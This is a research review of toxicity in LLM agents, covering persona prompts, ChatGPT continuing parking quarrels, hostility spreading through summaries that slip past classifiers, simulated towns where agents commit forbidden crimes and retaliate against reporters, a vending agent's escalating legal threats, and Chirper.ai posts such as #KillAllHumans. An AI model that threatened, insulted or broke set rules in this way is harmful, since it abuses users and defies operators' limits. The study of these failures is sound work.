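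In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues compared replies by nine open models with those of real users on X, Bluesky and Reddit. They trained programs to tell the two apart, and toxicity was among the most useful features for identifying nearly every model's replies. According to a press article quoted by the blogger Stephen Downes, the models' toxicity scores were "consistently lower than authentic human replies across all three platforms".

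That comparison also used personas. GPT-4o wrote a description of each person's interests and style from their past replies. Adding this description to a plain request for a reply did not generally make a model's text more human-like, and sometimes made it easier to detect. Pagan and colleagues had more success with examples of the person's own writing, although toxicity still helped to identify the models on X and Reddit.

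Together with the experiment on X users, this suggests that a summary of a person reduces a model's politeness much less than a sample of the person's writing does. However, the human replies are a low standard for politeness, because they came from a Reddit politics forum, where people arguing are probably ruder than people in most places where companies use agents. An agent could therefore be politer than those users and still be far too rude for a help desk.

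### Whether a persona prompt counts as provocation

Suppose an operator describes an agent as a fierce debater who never backs down. A user asks it a civil question about tax, and the agent calls the user a moron. The user did nothing to provoke the insult, so the operator's description may have caused it.

The persona can cause the hostility, which is one argument for counting it as provocation. In the trait experiments, the model and the opening stayed the same and only the description changed. The model also receives the persona and the conversation as a single text, so it would be odd to count "you hate stupid questions" as provocation when a user types it but not when an operator does. Ignoring the persona would also let an operator write an aggressive character and then blame the model for the character's behaviour.

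The opposing argument is that provocation, in the ordinary sense, is usually something that happens to someone, not part of their temperament. If a bad-tempered waiter insults a polite customer, nobody says that his temper provoked him. From the customer's side, nothing prompted the insult. A practical objection is that most agents have some sort of persona prompt, so if every persona counted as provocation, hardly any toxic output could be called unprovoked and the word would no longer be useful.

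This second argument is stronger when the model exaggerates a persona's hostility. Someone who asks for a realistic imitation of a voter has not asked for more insults than the voter writes, and someone who asks the model to speak as Muhammad Ali may want only his wit. In both cases the persona contributes to the toxicity, but the model adds some of the hostility itself.

A persona counts as provocation if it invites hostility. This is a better test than whether changing the persona would have prevented the insult. Hostile personas and explicit permission to use toxic language both count. A neutral persona does not, even if the agent would have been politer without it. Whether a combative persona counts depends on how close its description comes to hostile behaviour and on what the operator could have expected. Detailed instructions to be quick-tempered and critical come close to asking for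 insults, while "Agreeableness: very low" in a list of traits may have almost no effect.

An operator can test whether a persona prompt causes abusive output by running the agent with and without it. Suppose the agent insults people in 2% of civil conversations with the persona and in 0.01% without it. The persona then accounts for nearly all of the insults, and an operator who has seen those figures could foresee more. If the rates are the same, the persona is a poor explanation, however aggressive it sounds.

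Researchers can avoid some of the dispute by recording *who* provoked the agent. They could label the insult in the tax example "provoked by the operator, unprovoked by the user". The distinction also matters outside the laboratory, such as when judging the soul file of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh or the system prompt of xAI's Grok. It doesn't settle every case, because most of the toxic agents examined on Chirper.ai had no explicit instruction to be toxic. Hashemi and Macy also found that most toxic content on that site came from moderately toxic agents, so a few openly hostile characters are unlikely to account for most of it.

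## Experiments with hostile partners and simulated groups

Persona experiments change how an agent is described, while other experiments change who it interacts with. Researchers have had a model join a quarrel, added one hostile agent to a civil discussion, or let a whole population of agents interact. These experiments are the most direct tests of mirroring, and those with no hostile participants also show how often agents become toxic on their own.

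### ChatGPT in five parking disputes

Vittorio Tantucci and Jonathan Culpeper, linguists at Lancaster University, tested ChatGPT on five arguments over parking that people had filmed and posted on YouTube. Their paper, *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, starts from a principle they proposed in 2021, that people feel pressure to match the politeness or rudeness they receive. Someone can choose not to return an insult, but others will notice the restraint because they expected a reply in kind.

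The researchers gave ChatGPT the transcripts one turn at a time. At each step, the model received everything the people had said so far and had to write the "most plausible response" from one named speaker to another. The researchers compared this with what the person had really said, and asked ChatGPT to explain its choice. They scored every turn with this formula:

impoliteness = 2 × (rude set phrases) + (rude words) + (1 if aimed at "you") + (scaled length)

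The length term is zero for a turn of average length, positive for longer turns and negative for shorter ones. Without the length term, "idiot" scores 3, because it is both a rude word and a stock insult, and "you fucking idiot" scores 5.

They then drew each argument as a network. Each turn is a circle, with ruder turns drawn larger, and an arrow links it to the turn it answers. A thick arrow means the reply was ruder than the turn before it, so an escalating argument is easy to spot. Finally, they used regression, a statistical method for estimating how one quantity varies with another, to measure the differences between ChatGPT and the people.

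| Regression estimate | ChatGPT | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average impoliteness score | 1.04 | 1.57 |
| Rude words per turn | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Turns with implied impoliteness | 27% | 9% |

ChatGPT was less rude overall by an estimated 0.53 points, though the size of the gap is uncertain (95% interval 0.08 to 0.97).

ChatGPT often implied insults, mostly through sarcasm, instead of stating them openly. When one man threatened to smash another's glasses into his face, the second man swore at him. ChatGPT's version of the reply ended "real tough guy, aren't you?" The researchers found that implied rudeness was associated with a lower score relative to the previous turn, and concluded that ChatGPT used it to dampen conflict. However, their formula doesn't count implied rudeness, so a sarcastic reply scores low however offensive it is. Culpeper's earlier research suggests that people may find unconventional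 insults more offensive than stock ones. ChatGPT may therefore have been less polite than its average score suggests.

ChatGPT also produced open insults and threats as the arguments went on. Its score rose by about 0.08 per turn (interval 0.01 to 0.14), or about one point every dozen turns. In a dispute over a parking space for families, it wrote "I swear I'll key your fucking car." Sometimes it was ruder than the real speaker. A passenger in that dispute said "Excuse me" and asked the other man to move, but ChatGPT had her begin with "Jesus, get a grip".

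This is the "AI moral dilemma" mentioned earlier, the conflict between imitating people, who return hostility, and following moral training. Tantucci and Culpeper see no clear solution to it and argue that a long hostile conversation can override the training. Lancaster University's press release about the study, *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better*, goes further and says that AI systems "can learn to seek revenge".

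The experiment is poor evidence of revenge, because nobody insulted ChatGPT. Characters in a transcript insulted each other, and ChatGPT had to predict what one of them would say next. In the middle of a shouting match, a civil reply would often have been a bad prediction. When ChatGPT explained its answers, it discussed the speakers in the third person and considered what people usually do in such confrontations, which fits this reading. At some points it also asked the researchers to confirm that the material was for academic work and not meant to cause harm, and their confirmation may have served as a kind of permission.

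An earlier study by Quan and Chen, which the paper cites, comes closer to testing how ChatGPT responds to rudeness aimed at the model. ChatGPT's replies to rude prompts were less engaged than its replies to polite ones, but not clearly rude.

The rise over time is also hard to interpret because the people grew ruder as their arguments continued, and ChatGPT may only have matched the rudeness of each turn it answered. The regression includes the turn number but not the rudeness of that turn. The researchers could separate the effect of the latest turn from that of the earlier conversation by giving the model a late turn with and without that conversation.

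They also report that ChatGPT matched the rudeness of the previous turn about as closely as people did. The estimated difference was 0.10, but its interval runs from −0.44 to 0.65. That range includes a difference as large as the gap in overall rudeness, so the study can't show that ChatGPT and people reciprocate equally.

OpenAI responded that the study tested GPT-4o, which is no longer available, and that the company had since made its models more reliable in long conversations (Desmarais, 2026, *ChatGPT mirrors abusive language in heated conversations, study finds*). The results therefore don't describe current versions of ChatGPT, but they do show that a widely used model with safety training would write threats when its task was to continue a quarrel.

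### One hostile agent in a civil discussion

Researchers can test mirroring without asking a model to imitate a quarrel. Wang and colleagues did this in their study of contaminated memory, using the paired threads described earlier, which differ only in whether the first agent to reply is hostile or constructive. They told the later agents only to act as engaged users. Each thread began with a real post from Reddit's politics forum, and the researchers excluded posts that scored above 0.5 on Detoxify.

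They ran 200 pairs for each of several discussion shapes. In a chain, each agent answers the one before. In a tree, several agents answer each message. A cross-linked discussion adds links between the tree's branches. The table shows the average toxicity of the later messages, excluding everything the first agent wrote.

| Discussion | Hostile first agent | Constructive first agent |
|---|---|---|
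| Chain, one hostile reply | 0.269 | 0.0008 |
| Tree, one hostile reply | 0.108 | 0.0011 |
| Tree, repeated hostile replies | 0.226 | 0.0007 |
| Cross-linked, one hostile reply | 0.035 | 0.0011 |
| Cross-linked, repeated hostile replies | 0.156 | 0.0006 |
| Many branches, one hostile reply | 0.025 | 0.0003 |
| Many branches, repeated hostile replies | 0.061 | 0.0008 |

Toxicity rose in every case. It rose most in the chain, by 0.268, and least where the discussion had many branches, because agents there also read many civil messages. Repeated hostility had a larger effect than a single hostile reply.

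In these threads, the cross-linked discussions were less toxic than the plain trees, although Bisconti and colleagues expected denser connections to spread a deviation faster. The estimates for the trees are imprecise, so the result only weakly suggests that extra connections can dilute hostility as well as spread it.

The last column measures unprovoked toxicity, although the researchers included it only as a baseline. In those threads, agents discussed politics with no hostile participant, and the average score never exceeded 0.0011. At most 0.22% of the later messages scored 0.5 or more, because a larger share would by itself have raised the average above 0.0011. Agents that imitate online text would be expected to show some hostility in political arguments, but these agents almost never did.

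The low average is good evidence that GPT-4o mini, the model in these runs, was rarely toxic in short civil discussions. It is weaker evidence about deployed agents, because the chains were four messages long and no agent had a task that another could block. The average could also be this low if one in every thousand messages contained an insult.

### How a summary can carry hostility

In some of these threads, later agents read only the message they were answering and a model's running summary of the thread, which was at most 80 words long. The summaries of hostile threads scored as harmless, but the replies that followed were more toxic.

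The researchers call this "memory laundering" and measure it with the sub-threshold propagation gap, or SPG:

SPG(τ) = average toxicity of the next message after a hostile start − average toxicity of the next message after a neutral start

Both averages include only messages written after a summary that scored below the threshold τ. With τ set at 0.5, every summary in both versions scored below it, and the averages were 0.141 after a hostile start and 0.001 after a neutral one, a gap of 0.140.

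A summary can leave out every insult and still record that two sides are fighting, and the next agent may continue the fight. The instructions in this experiment made this more likely because they required the summarising model to capture the "tone of the discussion" as well as its key points. A summary of only what each person had argued might have passed on less hostility.

As described earlier, when agents saw only the summary, the gap was 0.097 and the average rise across later messages was 0.012. But that rise conflicts with another published figure, which is that the most toxic 5% of messages in the hostile threads scored about 0.68 or more. Those messages alone would bring the average score in the hostile threads to at least 0.034. Both figures could be right only if the neutral threads had been about 20 times as toxic as those in the table above. The effect of memory alone could therefore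 be larger than the reported average rise.

Wang and colleagues also report that the gap stayed at about 0.14 for thresholds as low as 0.03, with at least 99% of summaries passing. That can't be right either, because if 99% of the summaries scored below 0.03 and the rest below 0.5, the average would be under 0.04, and the paper gives an average of 0.085 for the hostile threads. The comparison at 0.5 doesn't depend on this claim.

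The researchers then tried to remove the hostility at different points.

| Treatment | Average rise in toxicity | SPG at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.168 | 0.140 |
| Rewrite toxic summaries | 0.024 | 0.086 |
| Redact toxic messages before storing them | 0.003 | 0.0004 |
| Rewrite toxic messages before storing them | 0.007 | 0.0006 |

Cleaning the messages before the model summarised them almost closed the gap, while cleaning the finished summary left more than half of it. The likely reason is that a classifier can recognise "you people are parasites" as toxic, but not after the model has rewritten it as "participants expressed strong disagreement".

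The order of the steps may not explain the whole difference. Cleaning a message before storage presumably also removes the insult from what the next agent reads directly, whereas cleaning the summary doesn't. A fairer test of timing would hide the original message from the agent in both cases. It is also unclear why rewriting summaries helped at all, since the filter was meant to act only on summaries that scored above 0.5, and without treatment none did.

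Memory mattered less in a second model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Its average rise was 0.130, not far below GPT-4o mini's, but its SPG was only 0.015. Both models mirrored hostility, but laundering was much stronger in GPT-4o mini.

The researchers also trained Llama not to mirror. They showed it hostile threads and rewarded it for preferring the reply an agent had written in the matching neutral thread. This cut the average rise from 0.130 to 0.061. Adding filters for stored messages and summaries reduced it to 0.006. A filter that removed toxic replies as soon as agents wrote them did worse, also leaving a rise of 0.061. Developers can therefore reduce mirroring, at least in short simulated threads, and they can use filters as well as training.

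### Contagion and moderation in COSMOS

Wang and colleagues instructed the hostile agent in their threads to be hostile, whereas Fidone and colleagues let hostility arise from a population of agents with mixed personalities. Their simulator, COSMOS, is the source of the 30 social media profiles discussed under persona prompts. In each of 50 rounds, every agent either posts on an assigned topic, such as abortion or climate change, or comments on someone else's text. An agent that comments sees the text it is answering and the post that began the thread.

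The toxicity of a text and the toxicity of its replies had a correlation of 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The researchers call this contagion. But they had instructed the agents to consider the context when deciding whether to use toxic language, so agents that reacted to toxic texts were partly following instructions. Some topics may also attract hostility from everyone, which would produce a correlation even if no agent influenced another.

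In a second, more convincing test, the researchers put the five most toxic agents in a group with the least toxic one and ran them for 250 rounds. All six became more toxic than they had been in the full population. Their profiles had not changed and they had no memory of earlier conversations, so the increase most likely came from the texts they were answering.

COSMOS also repeats each simulation with a moderator, keeping everything else the same. When an agent writes something that scores above 0.6 on Perspective, the moderator can send a warning, which stays in the agent's memory, or ban the agent after repeated offences. Warnings had only a small effect on total toxicity. Averaged here over the five runs, a standard message reduced it by about 2%, and a message that the simulator's language model, acting as moderator, wrote for that particular agent in whatever tone it chose reduced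 it by about 8%. Fidone and colleagues conclude that personalised moderation works better, though only one of the five runs showed a reduction that was statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Banning agents after their second toxic text cut total toxicity by 53%, but it also removed 45% of all posts and comments, so most of the drop came from having less text. The average toxicity of the remaining text was only about 15% lower.

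The moderated runs also offer some evidence of contagion. In one thread, a warned agent wrote a milder reply than it had in the unmoderated version, and so did the next agent, which had received no warning. Only the warning had changed, so the second agent must have been responding to the first. This is a single example, but it suggests that milder replies can spread between agents in the same way as hostile ones.

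### Emergence AI's simulated towns

Longer simulations can show whether hostility develops without researchers deliberately introducing it. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated town that their company, Emergence AI, built for this kind of study. Ten agents live in it, each with a role such as scientist, engineer or conflict mediator. They can talk, write diaries, work, vote on laws and use more than 120 tools. They die if their energy runs out.

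The company ran five versions of the town for 15 days. Four used a single model for all ten agents, and the fifth mixed the models. The table combines survival figures from the company's report with crime totals from Fortune (2026) and Gizmodo.

| Model | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0, all dead within four days |
| Gemini 3 Flash | More than 183 | 10 |
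| GPT-5 mini | 2 | 0, all dead within a week |
| Mixed | Medium level of violence | 3 |

The roles, rules and starting conditions were the same in every town, so the choice of model clearly mattered. However, the figures count simulated punches, thefts and arson, not toxic output. An agent that spent all day calling its neighbours worthless would not raise the total. The company's report defines a separate category for violations through speech, which includes blackmail and coercion, but the company says it has not yet measured those two systematically.

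The crimes are still relevant because punching or threatening another agent is hostility towards a particular target. The question is whether anything in the town prompted the hostility.

The tools may have contributed to the crimes. Agents could choose actions called "punch" and "intimidate", and the software offered them when an agent's recent reasoning suggested they were relevant. The town's constitution, the agents' standing instructions and the tool descriptions all prohibited violence and theft. A model that receives a list of forbidden acts along with the means to commit them might treat the situation as a story in which someone commits them. The Claude agents had the same tools and committed no crimes, so the tools alone can't explain the crimes.

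At least one persona seems to have encouraged violence more directly. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) rebuilt a smaller version of the town from the prompts and logs that Emergence AI released. They report that the profile of an agent called Anchor includes an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", including through "physical confrontations". In one set of 26 runs with a newer Grok model, Anchor committed 827 of the 917 crimes.

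By the test for personas used earlier, this profile counts as provocation by the operator, so it would be wrong to describe Anchor's violence as hostility that simply emerged over time. The other nine agents still committed 90 crimes between them, though some may have been responses to Anchor. Running the town with a harmless profile in Anchor's place would help to show whether they were.

The rebuilt town can't show how common violence would be in the original, because Hyland-Wood and colleagues adjusted it until it was about as violent as the original Grok town. In these runs, they also gave agents a reward for crime, because the original had offered nothing of value. Anchor's share of the crimes is more informative than the total. Even before the researchers added the reward, most crime came from Anchor, and nearly all of it was intimidation.

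A blocked goal doesn't explain the crimes in the original town well. Agents were under pressure to survive, but committing crimes didn't help them survive. Hyland-Wood and colleagues infer from the released logs that the agents died from lack of energy, not violence. In their own town, agents often died with unspent credits that would have bought more energy. All the GPT-5 mini agents died, yet they committed only two crimes, so a threat to an agent's survival doesn't reliably make it aggressive.

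Attacks did increase after a different kind of setback for offenders in the rebuilt town, when another agent reported their crime and the system upheld the report. The offender often retaliated against the agent that had reported the crime. There were 61 of these retaliatory crimes across ten runs, 25 of them in a single run. Anchor, whose profile called for conflict, treated being reported as more conflict in its written reasoning. The reports acted as provocation even though they were a legitimate response to a crime.

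The simulation's creators offer another explanation in a blog post that Fortune quotes. They argue that over long periods, agents stop following rules mechanically and begin to explore the boundaries. The results don't show that long periods are necessary. The Grok town collapsed in four days, and the rebuilt one became violent within three simulated days. To show that time matters, researchers would need to find agents that behave well at first and turn hostile later, with no new provocation in between. That would be difficult in the original town, where agents received live news and had internet access, either of which could have introduced hostile material.

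The results are also uncertain because of chance. In the first experiment with the rebuilt town, three runs under the same rules produced from 0 to 33 crimes. Akkil and colleagues say that they ran each version of the original several times and that the overall pattern was consistent, but they report only one representative run for each. Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe the original as having only one run per model. The difference between no crimes in the Claude town and 183 in the Grok town is large enough to take seriously, but smaller differences between models could easily be due to chance.

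The mixed town is the most relevant to mirroring. Akkil and colleagues found that agents built on the same model behaved differently there than among copies of themselves, and they conclude that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the population around it. This fits the result when COSMOS put a mild agent among hostile ones. But all of an agent's neighbours were different in the mixed town, so the comparison can't show which of them changed its behaviour.

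### Threats from a vending machine agent

An agent can also become hostile when nobody it deals with is hostile. *Vending-Bench* (2025), a test from the company Andon Labs, has a single agent run a simulated vending machine business over a long period, ordering stock from suppliers by email and setting prices to try to make a profit. In one run, an agent built on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, wrongly concluded that a supplier had cheated it. It sent the supplier increasingly extreme legal threats and eventually demanded a refund within one second.

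A blocked goal explains these threats better than it explains the crimes in Emergence AI's towns, because the agent was trying to get its money back and a threat might conceivably have helped. But a one-second deadline couldn't have helped, so strategy doesn't explain how extreme the messages became.

Mirroring may explain the rest. The agent wrote each new email with its earlier threats already in the record, so it could have been matching its own tone. Researchers could test this by stopping the run after the first threat, replacing that message with a polite complaint, and letting the agent continue. If the later emails stayed polite, the agent's own words had driven the escalation. If the threats returned, the cause would more likely be its mistaken belief that the supplier had cheated it.

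## Observation of Chirper.ai, a social network of agents

In all the experiments so far, researchers chose the situation. Chirper.ai, which opened in April 2023, records what tens of thousands of agents wrote when nobody was testing them. It resembles X, but an agent runs every account. Several research teams have analysed its posts. Their data probably cover many of the same accounts, so agreement between their findings is not independent confirmation.

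### How the platform works

A person creates an agent by writing a short description of its identity, interests and personality. According to Zhu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing LLM-driven Social Network*, the agent then writes its own backstory from that description and begins to interact with other agents. Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026), in *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents*, report that the platform adds standing instructions to the description, telling the agent to act autonomously and pursue its own goals.

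From then on, the agent repeatedly picks an action from a menu that, according to Hashemi and Macy, includes posting, replying, liking, following, searching the web and looking up trending posts. Fadaei and colleagues describe the agent's limited memory as a short summary of whether past encounters with another agent were broadly positive or negative.

The studies differ on how much control people keep over their agents. Fadaei and colleagues say that creators can only watch, but Zhu and colleagues mention a feature that lets creators direct an agent to comment on a particular post. If people used it often, they chose some of the posts that agents replied to, although the agents still wrote the replies.

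### The models behind the agents

Coppolillo and colleagues report that Nous-Capybara, an open model, wrote 48% of the content and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 34.7%. Most of the rest came from other open fine-tuned models, such as Airoboros (7.8%), Dolphin (4.7%) and Spicyboros (1.5%). Some of these, including Dolphin, were made to refuse fewer requests than ordinary assistants. GPT-4, the strongest model listed, wrote 0.3%.

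Chirper.ai ran on ChatGPT in its first months, according to *Are you in a Masquerade?*, and moved to open models around July 2023, according to Fadaei and colleagues. They also say that most agents ran on Claude 3.7 during their study, but that can't be right, because their data end in April 2024 and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 in 2025.

All of these models are now several generations old, so the toxicity rates on Chirper.ai are weak evidence of how often a current model would insult someone. The way hostility passes from posts to replies may have changed less, since agents still continue from the text they read, but this would need testing with current models. Coppolillo and colleagues could not compare models closely because a few models wrote most of the content, so the models that refused less often may have written much of the toxic text.

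### How many texts and how many agents were toxic

Zhu and colleagues give the most useful figures on how common toxic text was. They collected 7.8 million posts and comments by 65,856 agents and scored them with Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service, using a threshold of 0.5. About 1.5% of the texts were harassing, 1.3% toxic, 0.8% profane and 0.6% insulting.

They compared these with 16 million posts from 2024 on the largest server of Mastodon, a network similar to X whose users are mostly people. The agents wrote harassing texts almost four times as often as Mastodon's self-declared bots (1.50% against 0.40%). Many of those bots presumably just post news or other automatic updates, so the comparison with people is more informative. The kinds of abuse that were most common among people also tended to be most common among agents, with a rank correlation of 0.9. This is what we would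 expect if agents imitate their training text, but the correlation is based on only five categories.

Zhu and colleagues found more than 232,000 mentions of accounts that did not exist, so some insults that name an account may not have been aimed at a real agent.

Other widely quoted figures count agents instead of texts.

| Study | Share of agents | Agents included | What an agent had to write |
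|---|---|---|---|
| Hashemi and Macy | 31% | About 32,000 that wrote in English | At least one post above 0.5 on Perspective |
| Coppolillo and colleagues | 61% | Those in their prediction test | At least one reply above the 90th percentile on Detoxify |
| Zhu and colleagues | 31% | 55,928 whose descriptions were not abusive | At least one abusive post or comment |

The first two figures do not conflict. A tenth of all texts count as toxic under Coppolillo and colleagues' threshold, compared with 1.3% under the fixed threshold in Zhu and colleagues' study, so more agents will reach the first threshold at least once. The two teams also used different classifiers, and only Coppolillo and colleagues restricted the count to replies. The two figures of 31% match by coincidence, since they cover different agents and different kinds of text. All three figures would be higher if the agents had written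 more.

### Replies to toxic and harmless posts

Coppolillo and colleagues collected 10.4 million texts by about 75,000 agents, which more than 30,000 people had created. They report that most toxic replies followed toxic posts, but a substantial share followed harmless ones. Zhu and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since only 34,300 (16.6%) of the 207,045 abusive comments in their data were on abusive posts.

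The different thresholds could explain most of this disagreement. In Zhu and colleagues' data, an average of 16.7% of the comments on an abusive post were abusive, compared with 2.0% on other posts. Suppose a toxic post is eight times as likely as a harmless one to draw a toxic reply. If 2.4% of the posts that agents answer are toxic, about 16% of toxic replies will follow toxic posts. If 10% are toxic, which is roughly what a 90th-percentile threshold would produce, the share rises to 47%. The agents could therefore behave identically in both studies and still produce very different percentages. This calculation does not appear in either paper.

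The eightfold difference is better evidence than either share, and it supports mirroring. But the median abusive post drew no abusive comments, so the difference doesn't mean that such posts usually provoke them.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that agents "independently choose" to write abusive comments on non-abusive posts. Some of those comments are probably classifier errors. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of harmless comments, it would produce about 60,000 false positives, around a third of the 172,745 comments flagged as abusive on non-abusive posts. A 1% error rate is plausible because a text counted as abusive if it exceeded the threshold in any of 12 categories.

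The same study suggests that agents copy abusive posts. Abusive comments had an average similarity of 0.878 to the posts they answered when those posts were abusive and 0.846 when they were not, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. But two abusive texts may be similar even if neither copies the other. A better test would compare each comment with abusive posts on the same subject that the agent had not answered.

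Coppolillo and colleagues also tested whether more toxic posts draw more toxic replies. They compared posts between the 90th and 95th percentiles for toxicity with posts above the 95th, and found no significant difference in the replies. They conclude that beyond a certain point, extra toxicity in a post has little effect. But if over 97% of the texts score below 0.5, as the earlier study of the site found, all the posts in the lower group and some in the upper one were mild. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how agents respond to open abuse.

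The researchers also found a correlation of 0.957 between the number of toxic posts an agent answered and the number of polite replies it gave to them. They take this as a sign that toxic posts do not necessarily draw toxic replies. That conclusion is right, but the correlation is weak support for it, because it comes largely from using total counts, which are both higher for more active agents. One agent might answer 100 toxic posts and be polite 90 times, while a less active agent might answer 10 and be polite 9 times. The correlation will be close to 1 whenever most replies are polite.

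### Does exposure make an agent toxic?

Coppolillo and colleagues found that agents that had answered more posts were more likely to have written toxic replies, even when the posts counted were harmless. They conclude that repeated interaction increases the risk even without harmful content, but the activity effect described earlier could explain much of the rise. To show that interaction changes agents, they would need to find that an agent's hundredth reply is more likely to be toxic than its tenth.

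The researchers suggest that monitoring exposure could provide an early warning, but their prediction test, which was right 87% of the time, has another weakness besides the activity effect. As they describe it, the test counts all the toxic posts an agent answered, including those it answered after its first toxic reply. A real warning system would have only the posts the agent answered before that reply.

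The correlation of −0.814 between ITRR and STRR doesn't settle the matter either, because it results partly from how the two measures are defined.

Fadaei and colleagues use a method that would deal with some of these problems. They studied whether agents' language was stereotypically masculine or feminine, not whether it was toxic, but they faced a similar question. Agents might become more like the accounts they follow, or they might follow accounts that already resemble them. The researchers gave each agent a weekly score and modelled how it changed:

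change in score = a × (own score last week) + b × (average score last week of the accounts it follows) + agent effect + week effect + error

The coefficient b measures influence. The agent effect accounts for lasting differences between agents, such as their personas, and the week effect accounts for changes that affect all agents. Fadaei and colleagues found that agents followed accounts with similar gender scores and that their own scores moved towards those of the accounts they followed. With toxicity scores instead of gender scores, the same model could help distinguish agents that are always hostile from those that become hostile after following hostile accounts.

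### What the agents had read

All these analyses depend on knowing what an agent read, but outsiders can see only which posts it answered. Coppolillo and colleagues tried and failed to infer what else each agent read from the accounts it followed, possibly because agents also read posts by accounts they had no connection with. According to Fadaei and colleagues, the platform's software offered an agent a small set of possible actions at each step, typically drawn from recent activity on the site.

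Memory is another possible source of hidden provocation. When an agent on Chirper.ai answers another agent's harmless post, its own summary may still describe their last encounter as negative.

Something similar can happen within a thread. Coppolillo and colleagues mention that an agent may comment more than once on the same post, which suggests that agents sometimes hold conversations in the comments. A rude comment under a soup recipe might be an answer to another rude comment, but the study would count it as spontaneous because it treats the recipe as the stimulus.

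Unseen exposure could therefore explain part of the spontaneous toxicity, but nobody knows how much. It is also a convenient explanation, because it could be offered for any toxic reply. Paired experiments avoid this problem by controlling everything an agent reads. For Chirper.ai itself, the platform's logs could show how often a toxic reply to a harmless post came from an agent whose input contained no hostility.

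### Descriptions and backstories

Coppolillo and colleagues also checked whether people had told the toxic agents to be toxic. They took agents that had given toxic replies to both toxic and harmless posts, and asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash whether each agent's description was "meant to be toxic", giving hate speech, suicidal thoughts, conspiracy theories and sexual content as examples. About 68% of the agents passed.

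Most of the descriptions that failed did so because of sexual content, and hate was the second most common reason, so Gemini flagged fewer than 16% of the agents' descriptions mainly for hate. This strengthens the claim that people seldom asked for hatred outright. But Gemini's instructions did not mention anger, cruelty or rudeness. The 68% are therefore only the agents whose descriptions lacked certain kinds of explicit instruction, and some of them may have had combative personas.

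The description is also only part of the persona. Zhu and colleagues found that 1,497 agents, 2.7% of those with non-abusive descriptions, had written themselves abusive backstories. Most of these backstories were classed as violent, and those made up 39% of all violent backstories on the site. This is some of the clearest evidence from Chirper.ai that a model can add hostile material on its own, because each agent wrote its backstory before it interacted with others. However, a backstory about a soldier can be violent without being hostile to anyone.

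Descriptions look more important when researchers count harassing texts instead of agents. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the 15% or so of agents with abusive descriptions wrote roughly 56% of the harassing texts, about seven times as many per agent as the others. A minority of creators therefore accounts for much of the harassment. The other 44% of these texts came from agents with non-abusive descriptions, so descriptions don't explain all of it.

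Hashemi and Macy compared the influence of backstories with that of other agents. They trained a program to predict whether an agent's posts were mainly for or against humans. With only the agent's backstory, the program had an F1 score of 80 out of 100. Adding the posts and opinions of the agent's neighbours in the network raised this to 83. For political leaning, the scores were 64 and 69. The backstory accounted for most of the score in both cases, though the researchers stress how much the neighbours helped.

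Other results from the same study favour social influence. The longer agents spent on the site, the less their posts resembled their backstories. The similarity between connected agents' posts also rose sixfold over a year, and it rose even among agents with no backstory. But the platform changed its models during this period, which could have made all agents' posts less like their backstories and more like one another. Comparing connected and unconnected agents over the same months would help rule this out.

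### Hostility towards "humans"

Humans were the seventh most popular topic on Chirper.ai and a major theme of toxic posts, according to Hashemi and Macy. The best-known example is the hashtag #KillAllHumans, which agents used in posts about a fictional "Human Extinction Celebration". Toxic posts were also often about sports, music, games and gender.

Only 91 agents, about 0.3% of those in the study, used #KillAllHumans, while 1,833 used #AIRights. The agent that started #KillAllHumans had few connections, and the hashtag never spread widely. Hashemi and Macy had GPT-4o mini label each post about humans as positive, negative or neutral, and found that agents tended to be either clearly positive or clearly negative. Posts about humans contained slightly more anger and disgust than posts in general, but the largest increase was in optimism.

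This theme more likely came from agents playing a hostile character than from a real grievance. Science fiction has many AIs that want to exterminate humanity, and AI was among the five most common topics in the agents' backstories. The strong link between an agent's backstory and its attitude to humans also fits this explanation. Once a few agents had adopted such a character, they could have kept the hashtag going by mirroring each other.

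Conservative posts were more toxic on average than liberal or moderate ones, but it is again unclear whether this came from the personas or the models. The people who wrote the persona descriptions may have asked for angry conservatives, or the models may have turned ordinary conservatives into caricatures. GPT-4o mini also labeled each post's politics from its text, so an angry tone may have affected the label.

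### Why toxic agents cluster less than toxic people

Toxic users on human social networks tend to be connected to each other, and this tendency was weaker among the agents on Chirper.ai. Hashemi and Macy measured it with assortativity, which is 1 if every link joins two toxic or two non-toxic accounts and about 0 if links are unrelated to toxicity. When they counted an account as toxic after one toxic post, assortativity was 0.064 for the agents, compared with 0.125 and 0.150 in two human networks. When they required four toxic posts, it was 0.100 for the agents and at least 0.200 in the human networks.

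This is weak evidence against contagion if the platform mostly shows agents recent activity, because links would then have little effect on what they read. Hostility that spreads between connected accounts should produce clusters, but it could also spread through the site without following the links.

Another of the study's measures gives evidence against clustering. Among agents with at least eight toxic posts, links to non-toxic agents were more than twice as common as expected. This is probably because agents with so many toxic posts were very active and had more links of every kind, which affects the two measures differently.

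Zhu and colleagues found that agents whose posts and comments were at least 20% abusive had slightly more followers than other agents (33 against 29) and followed slightly fewer accounts (26 against 29). The researchers trained a program to identify abusive agents from their connections alone and suggest that platforms could use it. In a test with equal numbers of abusive and non-abusive agents, the program found 83% of the abusive ones, and 63% of the agents it flagged were abusive. But only 1,541 of the site's 45,415 active agents were abusive by the 20% standard, so at the same error rates, about 94% of the agents flagged on the real site would not be abusive.

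Other agents don't seem to reward toxicity much with attention either. In Hashemi and Macy's study, about 80% of the toxic agents got slightly more engagement on their harmless posts, while the other 20% got far more on their toxic ones.

### Agents without backstories

The site also provides a possible natural experiment, because 4,805 of the agents that Hashemi and Macy studied had no backstory. If personas cause most of the toxicity, these agents should have been much less toxic than the rest. If the training data or the conversations cause it, they should have been about as toxic as the rest.

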